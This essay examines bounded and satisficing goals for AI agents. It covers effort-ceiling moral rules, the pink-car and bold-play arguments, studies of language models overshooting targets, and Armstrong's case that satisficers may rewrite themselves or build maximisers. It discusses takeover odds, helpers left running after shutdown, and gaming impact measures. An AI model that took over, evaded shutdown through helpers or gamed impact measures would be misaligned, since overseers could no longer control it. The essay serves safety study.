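The rule forbids getting up from Bradley's chair, because staying put takes no more willpower and does more good. Chappell uses a theory of blame to set the ceiling, X, at the amount of willpower a particular agent must be ready to use to show adequate concern for others. A malicious person who finds it hard not to interfere therefore gets no exception, because that person's ceiling is at least high enough to resist the malice. If a selfish person becomes kinder, their ceiling might drop to a quarter of its old level.

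Chappell uses willpower rather than personal cost because some sacrifices are much harder to make than others of the same size. Deciding to give away a large part of your savings is difficult if you have never considered it before. If you had instead set up the same payment while sleepwalking and grown used to the idea in a dream, leaving it in place would cost just as much money but would probably take less willpower.

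The rule still permits an occasional bad act. Chappell imagines someone who is using willpower to resist popping a child's bubble when a charity worker asks for a last-minute donation that would do far more good. If the person can't manage both, under the rule they may pop the bubble and donate.

Chappell's selection rule reverses the least-effort rule, which requires a certain amount of utility and minimises effort. Chappell's rule limits how much effort the agent must make, and the agent maximises utility within that limit. If the agent makes more effort than it must, the rule doesn't determine how much more.

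A program has no obvious equivalent of willpower. Suppose a designer limited minutes of work instead, and counted only paperclips as utility. A machine limited to five minutes could take the clips from the patient records, while one limited to 5,000 minutes would have to take over the factory. Chappell's rule excludes so many harmful acts partly because the utility it maximises already includes everyone's welfare.

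The requirement to be efficient can also be too strict. Slater had argued in an earlier paper that Chappell's theory can forbid taking your mother to your favourite restaurant instead of hers, even if you didn't have to take her anywhere. The theory forbids this when her favourite would produce slightly more happiness for the same effort. It would also forbid buying yourself a lemonade if a cola from the same machine would please you more. Slater concedes that Chappell could accept these as minor wrongs.

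Weber's *When Enough Is Not Enough* (2025) develops the objection with the example of someone who decides to donate all their savings to either hunger relief or medical research. The research will do slightly less good, but they find it a little easier to give to because their mother worked on the disease being studied. If such a small difference in ease doesn't count, Chappell's rule forbids the research donation. If it does count, the rule permits the donation, but it also permits rescuing two people from a fire and leaving a third because the rescuer dislikes him.

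### A murder that takes slightly less effort

The heavy sandbag is easy enough to throw that people would blame Mary for not throwing it. Her effort ceiling would therefore be high enough that she would be required to throw it, and Chappell's theory would probably forbid the original murder. Slater avoids this problem by using cases in which the agent may do nothing at all.

Slater begins with an example by the philosopher Joe Horton. You can save one or two children from a collapsing building, but either way the building will crush your arms. You may presumably refuse such a sacrifice. If you do go in, you should save both children, and Chappell's rule also requires this, because saving the second takes no extra effort. But suppose saving the second child also means catching his cold, which makes it very slightly harder to go through with. Saving one child is then the most good you can do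 with the effort it takes, so the rule permits you to leave the other.

Slater's general recipe has three options, with the ceiling at zero. The "good" in the table could be any measure of how much better the outcome is.

| Option | Effort | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act badly | 5 | 10 |
| Act well | 6 | 10,000 |

Acting badly is permissible because nothing else does more good with five units of effort or less. Weber gives a version that involves murder. You are caught in a bear trap as a trolley rushes towards a group of people, and you can reach either of two bridges only by losing a leg. On the nearer bridge, you could stop the trolley by pushing a man onto the track. On the other, you could push a sandbag instead, but getting there would hurt a little more. Chappell's rule permits you to stay in the trap, push the man or push the sandbag.

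Chappell said that it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater therefore tries to repair the theory by requiring people who exceed the ceiling to do the most good they can at roughly their level of effort. Suppose giving any amount from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard, but giving £100 feels noticeably harder. A gift of £50 saves one child, £99 saves one child and buys some toys, and £100 saves two children. The repaired rule forbids giving £50, because £99 does more good for about the same effort, but it permits giving £99 even though one more pound would save another child.

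The rule could make the donor check again after each increase, comparing nearby amounts from £99 upwards. If each small increase does more good and feels only slightly harder, the donor can end up giving away an enormous sum. Used as a selection rule, a single check can stop just short of a much better option, but repeating it can lead from a modest starting point to something close to maximisation.

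Another repair forbids an option only if similar effort would do "significantly" more good. If significance is measured as a proportion of the good at stake, one murder may not count as significant when 1,000 people are on the trolley. If saving a life always counts as significant, a donor who has already given generously must keep giving as long as a few extra pounds would save someone. Slater notes that people who do only the bare minimum would still escape criticism.

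### Extra good for extra effort

Weber thinks these problems come from having a ceiling at all. Chappell's rule demands too much below the ceiling, where it requires you to go out in bad weather to deliver a spare bouquet to a neighbour who would enjoy it a little. On Weber's reading, the rule is also too permissive above the ceiling, because it would let someone stuck on a railway track save himself by blowing up a full passenger train.

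Weber's alternative compares the additional good with the additional burden. For a better but more burdensome option y, the ratio is

(u(y) − u(x)) / (e(y) − e(x)).

Option x is permissible if every option with a better outcome is more burdensome, and if this ratio is below some level k for each of them. e can stand for either willpower or personal cost, because Weber's argument doesn't depend on which one is right.

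Suppose k is 5,000 in the three-option recipe. Moving from doing nothing to acting well gains 10,000 units of good for six units of effort, a ratio of about 1,667, so doing nothing is permissible. Moving from acting badly to acting well gains 9,990 units for one unit of effort, so acting badly is forbidden. Acting well is permissible because nothing does more good. These are the verdicts Slater wanted, but they require k to lie between roughly 1,667 and 9,990, and Weber does not propose a value.

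This rule is closer to maximising than it looks. Rearranging the condition that the ratio is at least k gives

u(y) − k·e(y) ≥ u(x) − k·e(x).

Ties aside, the least burdensome permissible option is therefore the one that maximises u − k·e. An agent that follows Weber's rule and never does more than it must will behave exactly like a maximiser that penalises effort. If e measured side effects instead of effort, this would be the agent with the negative term for disruption, and k would be λ.

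A fixed k puts no limit on how much the rule can require. If every €50 saves a life and the first €50 is worth giving, the twenty-first may be worth giving too. The philosopher Ulla Wessels has suggested a "bulk discount", which would require a higher ratio of benefit to burden for people who already carry a heavy burden. Weber thinks this is unnecessary because each further €50 is usually harder to spare than the last, so the ratio falls without any change in k.

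Slater had considered a rule based on the same ratio, combined with a ceiling, and rejected it because of agents with unusual motives. Suppose one dangerous path leads to a gun with which the agent could shoot Bob, and an equally dangerous path leads to the sandbag. The agent hates Bob so much that she would need far more willpower to take the path to the sandbag. In the numerical example, if the sandbag takes her ten more units of effort instead of one, the ratio falls from 9,990 to 999, which is below 5,000, so the murder becomes permissible. Weber removes the ceiling, but the murder is still permissible if burdens are measured in willpower.

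One possible solution is to measure the effort a typical person would need. Most people don't long to shoot Bob, so the ratio would be high and the rule would forbid the murder. Slater objects that the main reason for considering willpower was to avoid demanding too much of the person who has to act, and this solution gives that up. The designer of a machine may not have that reason and could define effort in whatever way gave the best results, but would then have to decide in advance which plans the machine should find difficult.

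## How a capped goal can still lead to extreme action

A capped goal can give an agent a reason to take extreme action, whereas a rule that accepts any satisfactory plan permits harmful plans but gives the agent no reason to prefer them. An agent whose goal is capped at one pink car gains nothing from making a second. But it has to choose a plan before it knows what will happen. While it is unsure of success, it can still gain by making success more likely, and the cap doesn't limit what it will do to achieve that.

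### The pink car

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's pink car example on Arbital, a machine's expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink. Suppose the machine paints a car and puts this probability at 0.999. The remaining 0.001 covers everything that may have gone wrong, such as a faulty camera or a thief who has swapped the car for a blue one. A second camera might raise the probability to 0.9999. The machine loses nothing it values by installing the camera, so it does so even for a gain of 0.0009. The same reasoning supports adding a guard and spare pink cars. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility.

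Arbital also gives a general condition for extreme action. Suppose that for every prospect the agent could aim at, there is another it prefers that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule) to bring about. The agent will then use up all the energy in the universe, because stopping is never its best option. This holds however small the improvement, even if it is only in the twentieth decimal place.

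The condition fails if some plan makes success certain, since no further spending could improve on it. An agent that allows for errors in its own senses and reasoning will never assign success a probability of exactly 1, but a computer might do so by rounding. The usual 64-bit number format cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so a program that stored its chance of success in this format would eventually treat all its best plans as equal. Rounding is a poor safeguard, though, because a program that stored its chance of failure instead could still tell 10⁻¹⁷ from 10⁻¹⁸ and would keep spending to reduce it.

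The condition also fails if extra effort does more harm than good, for example, if a fourth guard is more likely to scratch the car than to protect it. The machine would then stop adding guards, though it might still take some other precaution.

### Charging for resources

The pink-car machine keeps spending because resources cost it nothing. Suppose instead that they have a price. If the machine spends r units on precautions, let its chance of failure be e⁻ʳ, so that each unit removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. If each unit costs c in utility, the machine maximises

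1 − e⁻ʳ − cr

At any point, a little more spending reduces the risk at a rate of e⁻ʳ per unit and costs c per unit. The benefit shrinks as r grows, and the machine stops when the two are equal:

e⁻ʳ = c, so r = ln(1/c)

The machine then accepts a chance of failure equal to c. If c is 0.001, it spends 6.9 units and accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk. If c is 1 or more, it spends nothing.

This result is reassuring in one way, because a designer who sets c a million times too low adds only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, units to the spending. But the increase is this small only if precautions reduce the risk quickly. If the chance of failure were 1/(1 + r), the risk would fall much more slowly, and the machine would stop at r = 1/√c − 1.

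| Cost per unit, c | Units spent if the risk is e⁻ʳ | Units spent if the risk is 1/(1 + r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 31 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |
| 0.000000001 | 20.7 | about 31,600 |

When c is already small, misestimating it by a factor of a million multiplies the spending in the last column by about a thousand or more. Someone who tested the machine on a task where precautions worked quickly could be badly surprised by a task where they worked slowly.

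A larger problem is that r can leave out some of what the machine does. Suppose the designer penalises the machine only for using electricity and paint. The machine can also protect the car by locking the neighbours in their homes, and s units of this reduce the risk as much as s units of electricity would. The chance of failure is now e^−(r + s), but only r is penalised. The machine will lock up as many neighbours as it can, as long as this reduces the risk at all, and will use less electricity as a result. Raising c makes no difference to the neighbours, because c applies only to r.

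An impact measure can fail even if it covers everything important, because a plan that only makes the measured impact look smaller scores as well as one that does less damage. Arbital warns that an agent trying as hard as possible to minimise its impact would search through strange extremes to improve the twentieth decimal place, and would tend to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. Designers want an agent that gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it, which brings back the question of what "fairly low" means.

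### When a cap makes an agent safer

A defender of capped goals can reply that an uncapped maximiser is worse, because it will accept terrible odds for a large enough prize. A machine that maximises the average number of paperclips would give up nine guaranteed paperclips for the earlier gamble, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹, while a machine whose utility stops rising at nine would refuse.

The pink-car machine would be similarly cautious. Let s be the probability of success if it stops now, and let w be the probability that an attempt to take over the world would work. Suppose a successful takeover would make the pink car practically certain, while a failed one would lead people to destroy the car. The machine then makes the attempt only if w is greater than s. If s is 0.999, it needs a takeover plan that fails less than one time in a thousand, and few plans that complicated would be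 so reliable against human resistance.

The cap helps when an ordinary plan is very likely to work, the drastic plan is unreliable, and a failed attempt at it would undo the success the agent already has. Greater ability can make a capped agent more dangerous or less so. A more capable agent might find a better takeover plan, which would raise w, but it might also get better at checking the paint, which would raise s and make the takeover less attractive.

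Much depends on whether failure costs the agent anything. A wall around the car, or a thousand more pink cars, can be added without putting the first car at risk. If a failed attempt leaves the original chance of success unchanged, trying gives the machine a total chance of

s + w(1 − s)

which is greater than s for any w above zero. With s at 0.999, even a precaution that works one time in ten raises the total to 0.9991. The cap therefore does little to discourage extreme precautions that carry no risk for the agent, however much harm they do to other people.

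The cap also gives no protection when the ordinary plan is likely to fail. If the machine has run out of paint and s has dropped to 0.05, a takeover with a 0.06 chance of success becomes the better option.

### Bold play

Gambling theory has an exact version of this last case. A gambler has $25 and cares only about reaching $100. She bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red and a winning bet pays an amount equal to the stake.

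One strategy is to bet everything until she either has the $100 or is ruined. She stakes $25 and, if she wins, stakes the resulting $50. She needs two wins in a row, which happen with probability

(18/38)² ≈ 0.224

or about 22 per cent. More generally, "bold play" means staking all one's money or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

The cautious-looking alternative is to bet $1 at a time. Let f(k) be the probability of reaching $100 from $k, so that f(0) = 0 and f(100) = 1. After one bet the gambler has either a dollar more or a dollar less:

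f(k) = (18/38) f(k + 1) + (20/38) f(k − 1)

Rearranging gives

f(k + 1) − f(k) = (10/9) [f(k) − f(k − 1)]

so each additional dollar improves her chances by 10/9 as much as the dollar before it. Adding up these improvements as a geometric series gives

f(25) = [(10/9)²⁵ − 1] / [(10/9)¹⁰⁰ − 1] ≈ 12.93 / 37,648 ≈ 0.00034

This is about 0.03 per cent, or one chance in 2,900.

The difference comes from how much money passes over the table. The casino keeps, on average, one nineteenth of every dollar staked.

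| Strategy | Total staked, on average | Chance of reaching $100 | Money at the end, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the $25 | $0 | 0 | $25.00 |
| Bold play | $49 | 22.4% | $22.44 |
| $1 at a time | $474 | 0.03% | $0.03 |

No strategy could give her more than a 25 per cent chance, because a higher chance would mean finishing with more than $25 on average in a game that loses money. Bold play comes close to this limit because it exposes little money to the casino's advantage. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy gives a higher chance of reaching the target when the odds are fair or against the gambler, as Chen and colleagues explain in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos in the presence of inflation*. Chen had previously proved that bold play remains the best strategy in an unfavourable even-money game when inflation keeps raising the target.

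An agent that follows the success-probability rule must therefore stake everything it has. An agent that maximises expected money would keep the $25, because every bet loses money on average. An agent whose utility equals its money up to $100 and stays level above that would also keep the $25, because it values the money it already has. Like the pink-car machine, this capped agent still has reason to make reaching its goal more certain, but it prefers a small shortfall to a large one. The gambler values all final amounts below $100 equally, so ending with $0 is no worse for her than ending with $25.

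In intermediate cases, the better choice depends on how much utility jumps at the target. Suppose the gambler values each dollar but suffers an extra penalty λ if she ends below $100, as in the model Bakó and Neszveda used. Bold play costs her $2.56 on average and reduces her chance of suffering the penalty by 22.4 percentage points, so it is better than keeping the money when λ exceeds about 11.4.

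Her attitude to risk reverses when she reaches the $100 target. She then refuses every bet that could take her below it, even bets that strongly favour her. Someone who watched a machine of this kind only while it was meeting its targets would think it very cautious, and would learn little about what it would do with a company's savings after a bad month.

### Animals and people below a target

Biologists have looked for the same reversal in animals that need a certain amount of food to survive the night. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the original experiment, in which Caraco and colleagues offered small birds called yellow-eyed juncos two feeders. One always gave the same number of seeds, and the other gave a varying number with the same average. Birds that were getting enough energy preferred the steady feeder, while those getting too little preferred the variable one.

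This became known as the energy budget rule. *Risk-sensitive foraging does not explain condition-dependent choices in settling reef fish larvae* notes that the rule applies even if the variable source provides too little food on average for the animal to survive, because an unusually large meal might still save it. The bird is then in the same position as the gambler with $25.

Later experiments have given the rule little support. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes the evidence from an extensive literature as weak. The results of *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* clearly contradict the rule. Mice chose between a safe and a risky source of sucrose with the same average payoff. Those with enough food and water chose the two equally often, while hungry or thirsty mice avoided the risky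 one. Rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* avoided risky food patches when the journey between patches was short and were indifferent when it was long. The longer journey made them less averse to risk, as the rule predicts, but did not make them seek it.

Part of the trouble may be that a laboratory animal's threshold is hard to observe. A hungry mouse won't necessarily die without a large meal. Lim and colleagues have also argued that animals should become indifferent to risk again when their energy is very low, so simply comparing hungry and well-fed animals can miss the effect.

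*Foraging in a non-foraging task* (Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Kolling and colleagues in which people made blocks of eight risky choices and received the rewards from a block only if the total reached a target set by the experimenters. Need was the amount still missing divided by the number of choices left, so someone 120 points short with three choices to go would have a need of 40. Participants took more risks as their need increased, as one would expect from bold play.

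Mochizuki and colleagues tested whether the pattern would appear without any target. In two online experiments, participants could take 10 points for certain or accept a gamble that gave either more points or nothing. Some participants saw mostly poor gambles and others saw mostly rich ones, but some gambles were shown to both groups. The group that saw mostly poor gambles accepted significantly more of these shared gambles in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026).

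In an accompanying simulation, an agent had to collect at least 850, 1,000 or 1,150 points in 60 choices to survive. Taking the certain 10 points every time yields only 600, so an agent that never gambles is sure to die. The risk attitude that maximized the chance of survival shifted towards gambling as the environment became poorer or the required score rose, while the one that maximized the average score stayed neutral.

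The simulation shows what a survival target would imply, but the participants had no such target. A gamble with a 50 per cent chance may simply look better among 40 per cent gambles than among 60 per cent ones. Mochizuki and colleagues could also reproduce the changes in risk-taking without including how many points people had already collected. Someone trying to reach a total should care about that number, so Kolling's experiment is better evidence about targets.

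### Language models with bounded goals

The pink-car machine and the gambler both pursue their goals correctly. A language model may instead understand a bounded goal and then fail to keep to it.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, on several simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each. In one, the model had to keep a quantity in an imaginary body near a target. At each step it chose how many units of food to consume, and the quantity also changed at random. The model could raise the quantity but not lower it, so when the quantity was too high, the right action was to consume nothing and wait. Small deviations carried no penalty. Both models mostly succeeded, so they could wait when they needed to.

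They did worse when they had two independent quantities to manage, each with a target of 100. Three runs by GPT-4o-mini went as follows:

| What happened to quantity B | B at the end, relative to target | A at the end, relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| Rose steadily from step 42 | 227 above | 5 above |
| Rose from step 8, then faster and faster from step 31 | 10,978 above | 3 above |
| Already too high, then rose further from step 67 | 131 above | 3 above |

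In each run the model kept quantity A under control but added too much to quantity B. In another simulation, the models could collect up to ten units per step, divided between two resources. The reward for each resource diminished as its total grew, so the best policy was to balance the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped collecting the second resource after ten steps and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results, but GPT-4o-mini still finished one such run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

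The paper does not report how often this happens, and its tables show selected failures. In a companion post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that some runs succeeded to the end and that models which went wrong usually did not recover. They consider logs of individual runs more interesting than plots averaged over many runs, because averaging hides failures that began at different steps and could affect either quantity. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but they could also have reported the number of failed runs, since a count does not depend on when a failure began or which quantity it affected.

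The models received lower rewards when a quantity rose too far above its target, so the runaway behaviour did not maximise their reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on maximisation when uncertain, or their training may have combined rewards in a way that favours pursuing one goal at the expense of the rest. They may also copy their own recent actions. In the run that ended 10,978 above target, the amounts for B included 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and much later 310, 315, 320 and 325. This looks at least as much like continuing a number pattern as like seeking more food, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It is also weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

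In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied models that set their own targets. Six models, including the two from BioBlue, started an investment game with $100. In each round they could leave with their money or take one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. In one version, the gambles offered a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times or a 10 per cent chance of 9 times, so each lost 10 per cent on average, differing only in risk. Half the games included an instruction to set a target. The study ran 2,400 games with each of its four prompts.

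| Result | Without the target instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy | about 19% | about 36% |
| Choices of the riskiest gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 48–50% |

An instruction to maximise the reward, by contrast, had no clear effect on bankruptcy. The effect of setting a target varied widely between models. It raised bankruptcies from 16 to 50 per cent of games for GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed them for Gemma-2-9B, at about 11 per cent.

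The models' move towards the riskiest gamble resembles bold play, since large swings help a player in a losing game who needs more money than they have. But a bold player stops on reaching the target, while the models raised theirs. The models also chose their own targets and could have chosen $100 and left at once, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a fixed target set by someone else.

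The bets in a second game, a slot machine, were even less like bold play. The machine paid three times the stake with a probability of 30 per cent. When GPT-4o-mini could bet up to $70, its average bet was only $15 to $20, and it played for 17 to 20 rounds. Over many moderate bets, the casino's advantage adds up, as it does for the gambler betting $1 at a time. Another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when every bet had to be $70, because it usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose a new stake of up to $70 each round, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models chose their stakes after a loss, when they tried to win their money back.

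## Whether a satisficer turns into a maximiser or builds one

The language models that kept raising their targets had abandoned the limits they set themselves. A satisficer that reasons correctly may also abandon its rule, because a plan to become a maximiser can satisfy that rule. Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011).

### What the 2011 argument proves

Armstrong's satisficer uses the expectation threshold. Its utility U is the number of paperclips and its threshold is nine, so it is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips (0.9 × 10 = 9). Armstrong could see the appeal of an agent that would not turn the universe into paperclips or obsessively count the ones it had.

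The trouble starts if the agent can rewrite its own program. Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality:

E(U, if agent A maximises U) ≥ E(U, if agent A satisfices U)

A satisficer sometimes passes over the option with the highest expected utility, so on average it cannot do better than a maximiser and may do worse. If it has a strategy S that reaches its threshold, it could instead rewrite itself as a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out S. This is the easier way to succeed if S is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong expected the rewrite to be simple for a self-improving agent. He concluded that unless designers find very good criteria for banning every variant of this rewrite, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

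One commenter doubted the inequality, because a cautious agent might refuse gambles that a maximiser would take. Armstrong replied that this caution is why the satisficer is worse at maximising expected utility. The inequality compares averages, so even a maximiser that takes the earlier 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble can count as doing better. The comparison also assumes both agents have the same information and abilities. Armstrong allowed one exception, for an agent that others would punish for being a maximiser.

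Even where the inequality holds, it gives the satisficer no reason to prefer the rewrite. Suppose the agent expects 9.5 paperclips if it stays as it is and 12 if it becomes a maximiser. Both figures are above its threshold of nine, so both plans are acceptable. The post's title says that satisficers want to become maximisers, but the inequality shows only that becoming one is acceptable to them.

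Armstrong stated the point more exactly in 2017, in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*. He described a satisficer as an agent that maximises g(E(U)), where g is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. A maximiser picks plan p over plan q if

E(U | p) > E(U | q).

Since g never falls when its input rises, it follows that

g(E(U | p)) ≥ g(E(U | q)),

and the satisficer may pick p too. Armstrong attributed the asymmetry to this change from > to ≥. A satisficer can always accept the maximiser's choice of 12, whereas a maximiser cannot accept 9.5 when 12 is available.

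Whether a satisficer rewrites itself as a maximiser depends on how it chooses among satisfactory plans. If it chooses the one that needs the least effort, it will rewrite itself whenever that is less work than doing the task directly. Bending nine paperclips from a spool of wire may well be easier than rewriting a program, but curing a disease probably isn't. The rewrite is also much the same for every task, so an agent that has worked it out once could reuse it.

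### An agent that is already above its threshold

One reader asked Armstrong why a satisficer would change if it expected to do well enough without changing. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser satisfies the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might not. If remaining a satisficer were always enough, the agent would remain one for ever and never get anything done.

This reply equates remaining a satisficer with doing nothing, but an agent can keep its rule and also plan to make nine paperclips. If it expects that plan to work, keeping the rule passes the test. The objection therefore refutes the claim that such an agent wants to change. It doesn't show that the agent will refuse to change, because an agent with no reason to become a maximiser may also have no reason to avoid becoming one.

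A satisficer needs only to take a satisfactory action now. Its rule doesn't require it to go on satisficing, so it need not favour plans that keep it above the threshold in future, as another reader had thought it would. Adding that requirement would give the agent a strange incentive to avoid evidence. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips and otherwise has none. If it checks, there is a one-in-ten chance that it will find none, and its expected utility will then drop from nine to zero. If its expected utility must never fall below nine, its safest course is to blind itself or switch itself off so that it cannot find out.

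### The game show

One reader asked why an agent that would do best by acting like a maximiser couldn't just act like one, without rewriting anything. A commenter called BruceyB then found a case in which the satisficer has to change.

In BruceyB's example, which he admitted was contrived, Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. She knows all this before the toss.

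| Sally's choice before the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Become a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Sally expects that as a satisficer she would accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. Her average would then be 8.5, which is too low. Becoming a maximiser would raise it to exactly 9, so she rewrites herself. This is the failure of independence seen earlier, in which an agent needs a plan that it has no reason to carry out when the time comes.

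The example depends on how Sally chooses between satisfactory options. BruceyB assumes that she takes the first one she meets, but after winning the toss she could refuse the 9 without breaking her rule, since 10 is satisfactory too. If she refuses with probability r, her average is

½ × 8 + ½ × (9 + r) = 8.5 + r/2

which reaches 9 only if r is 1. Choosing at random would give her 8.75. She must therefore be certain to refuse, and a rule that merely permits her to refuse cannot give her that certainty.

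But she can get it without becoming a maximiser, either by raising her threshold to 10 after the toss or by asking the host to withdraw the first offer. The game shows that a satisficer may have to constrain its future choices, and becoming a maximiser is only one way to do that.

The target also has to fall within a narrow range. With a target of 8.5 or less, Sally can stay as she is, and with a target above 9, even a maximiser would fall short. In general, a satisficer needs to change when its target is higher than what it expects to achieve under its present rule but no higher than what it could achieve under another. One example isn't enough to show how often this happens, because that depends on the tasks people give the satisficer.

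One critic thought BruceyB had confused two kinds of agent. The first is content with an expected utility of 9 and would see that the game already offered this. The second has a utility that stops rising at 9, so it would not care whether it got 9 or 10. The critic is right about the second agent, which averages 8.5 whichever offer it takes and so gains nothing from a rewrite. But the first agent can count on an average of 9 only if it can trust itself to refuse the first offer, which Sally cannot do.

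### Choosing the whole plan in advance

Sally's difficulty comes from deciding again after the toss. If she could commit at the start to a plan for the whole show, she would pick "refuse the first offer", the only plan that averages 9, and would not need to rewrite herself.

Updateless decision theory, introduced by Wei Dai, tells an agent to do roughly what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the theory with Omega, a powerful being that predicts the agent perfectly. Omega tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, because paying would only lose it $10. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth ½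 × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average.

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once to maximise expected utility never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For every such policy, they construct another with the same outward behaviour and no modification. For example, a robot that would have changed its circuits with a soldering iron can pretend to change them, then act as the changed robot would have acted. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, so the two policies have the same expected utility. This assumption fails in Armstrong's exception, where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.

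The theorem is about maximisers, but the same reasoning applies to a threshold. If a plan that includes a rewrite averages at least nine, the matching plan without the rewrite does too. A satisficer that plans ahead in a fair world therefore never needs to rewrite itself. It may still do so, because both plans are satisfactory.

Armstrong added a note to his post saying that satisficers of this kind would behave as maximisers in many situations. That is true of Sally's game, where only the best plan reaches the target. If the prize for losing the toss were 9 paperclips instead of 8, accepting the first offer would average 9 and refusing it would average 9.5, so both plans would pass. Sally could then use her old selection rule and choose whichever plan she thought of first, while a maximiser would still have to refuse. One commenter said more generally that an updateless satisficer stays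 closer to the original idea than a maximiser does, because the old way of breaking ties still applies among plans above the threshold.

An agent can rarely plan everything in advance, though. Armstrong noted that a satisficer with limited reasoning power might become a maximiser as a precaution if it wasn't sure it could work out all the right strategies beforehand. Demski and colleagues similarly find their own theorem "not very satisfying" because no realistic agent could compute its response to every situation at once.

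A second theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time, but it requires that the agent's choices do not work against each other. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and anything else earns nothing. An agent that expects to press red on the other occasion should press red now, so it can end up with $5. A satisficer with a threshold of $10 could have the same problem. If it is sure that it will press red on the other occasion, neither button meets the threshold, even though pressing green both times would.

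### Handing the task to a helper

A designer could try to prevent the rewrite by making the agent's program impossible to change. But the satisficer might then build a separate maximiser, as another commenter observed in 2011. Suppose an agent that needs nine paperclips writes a second program to make as many as possible, and expects it to make a million. The plan meets the agent's threshold as soon as the second program starts. After the ninth paperclip, the satisficer has no reason to intervene, and the second program keeps making more.

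Some helpers would be dangerous without being maximisers. The same commenter mentioned a von Neumann machine, which makes copies of itself as well as paperclips. If each machine built one copy a day, a single machine would become about a billion within a month. None would need to look for the best plan.

Tyler had described the problem in 2009 in *Stopping Superintelligence*, an essay on how to build a very capable agent that accepts being switched off. One difficulty is deciding what has to be switched off, because the agent may have built other machines and hired outside help. Its owners could turn off the original and leave its "minions" still working to finish the job.

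The essay suggests several remedies:

- Before it is switched off, the agent should enter a resting state, in which its utility depends on no longer doing what it did before. It then has a reason to call off its helpers.
- It should regard machines it has built as parts of itself and make sure that they are switched off too.
- It should keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop.
- People should turn it off and inspect it often.

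Tyler thought these steps would be "pretty effective", though he expected people to resist switching off such useful machines. He also saw a dilemma over whether the agent should care about what happens after it is switched off. An agent that cares has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage things, while one that doesn't can postpone problems until after the deadline. For example, an agent that gives no weight to anything after the year 2100 has no reason to prevent waste from leaking in 2101.

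The second and third remedies require the agent to know which machines and people count as its helpers, which is hard to define. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of a thermostat, which forces part of the world towards a particular temperature. A ban on building anything that optimises would rule out thermostats, while a ban on only complete maximising agents would allow many things in between. The agent could also add maximisation to its own reasoning piece by piece, since at many steps taking the highest-ranked solution would be just as easy as picking a good one at random.

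Minimising effort doesn't solve this either. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently intelligent person who wanted to avoid work might eventually build a powerful AI to do it, because building one takes only limited effort. A useful measure of effort would have to include the AI's work as well as the work of building it. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions in a trusted range, attract interest partly because they are less likely to delegate in this way.

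### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Yudkowsky and Armstrong both describe the problem by asking what kinds of successor a satisficer would approve of. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent that decides as it does. *Reflective stability* defines a stricter condition, under which an agent is stable in some respect if, when it can design a successor or change its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. For example, an agent that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible is stable in its goal, because it would only build agents with the same goal.

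Maximisers are stable only under some conditions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that a maximiser will not modify itself if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. A maximiser that doesn't know its actions can change its program may change it by accident. One built to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to modify itself.

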